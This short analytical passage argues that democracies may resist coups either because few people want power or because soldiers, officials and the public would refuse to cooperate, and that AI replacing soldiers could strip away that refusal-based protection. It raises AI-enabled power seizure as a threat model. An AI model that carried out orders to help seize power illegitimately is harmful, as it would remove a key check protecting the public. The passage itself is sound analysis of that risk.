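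Stable democracies may have few coups because hardly anyone in them wants to seize power, or because officers, officials and the public would refuse to go along with anyone who tried. AI that replaced soldiers might change little if the explanation is disposition, but could remove much of the protection if it is refusal. Coup data can't show which explanation is right.
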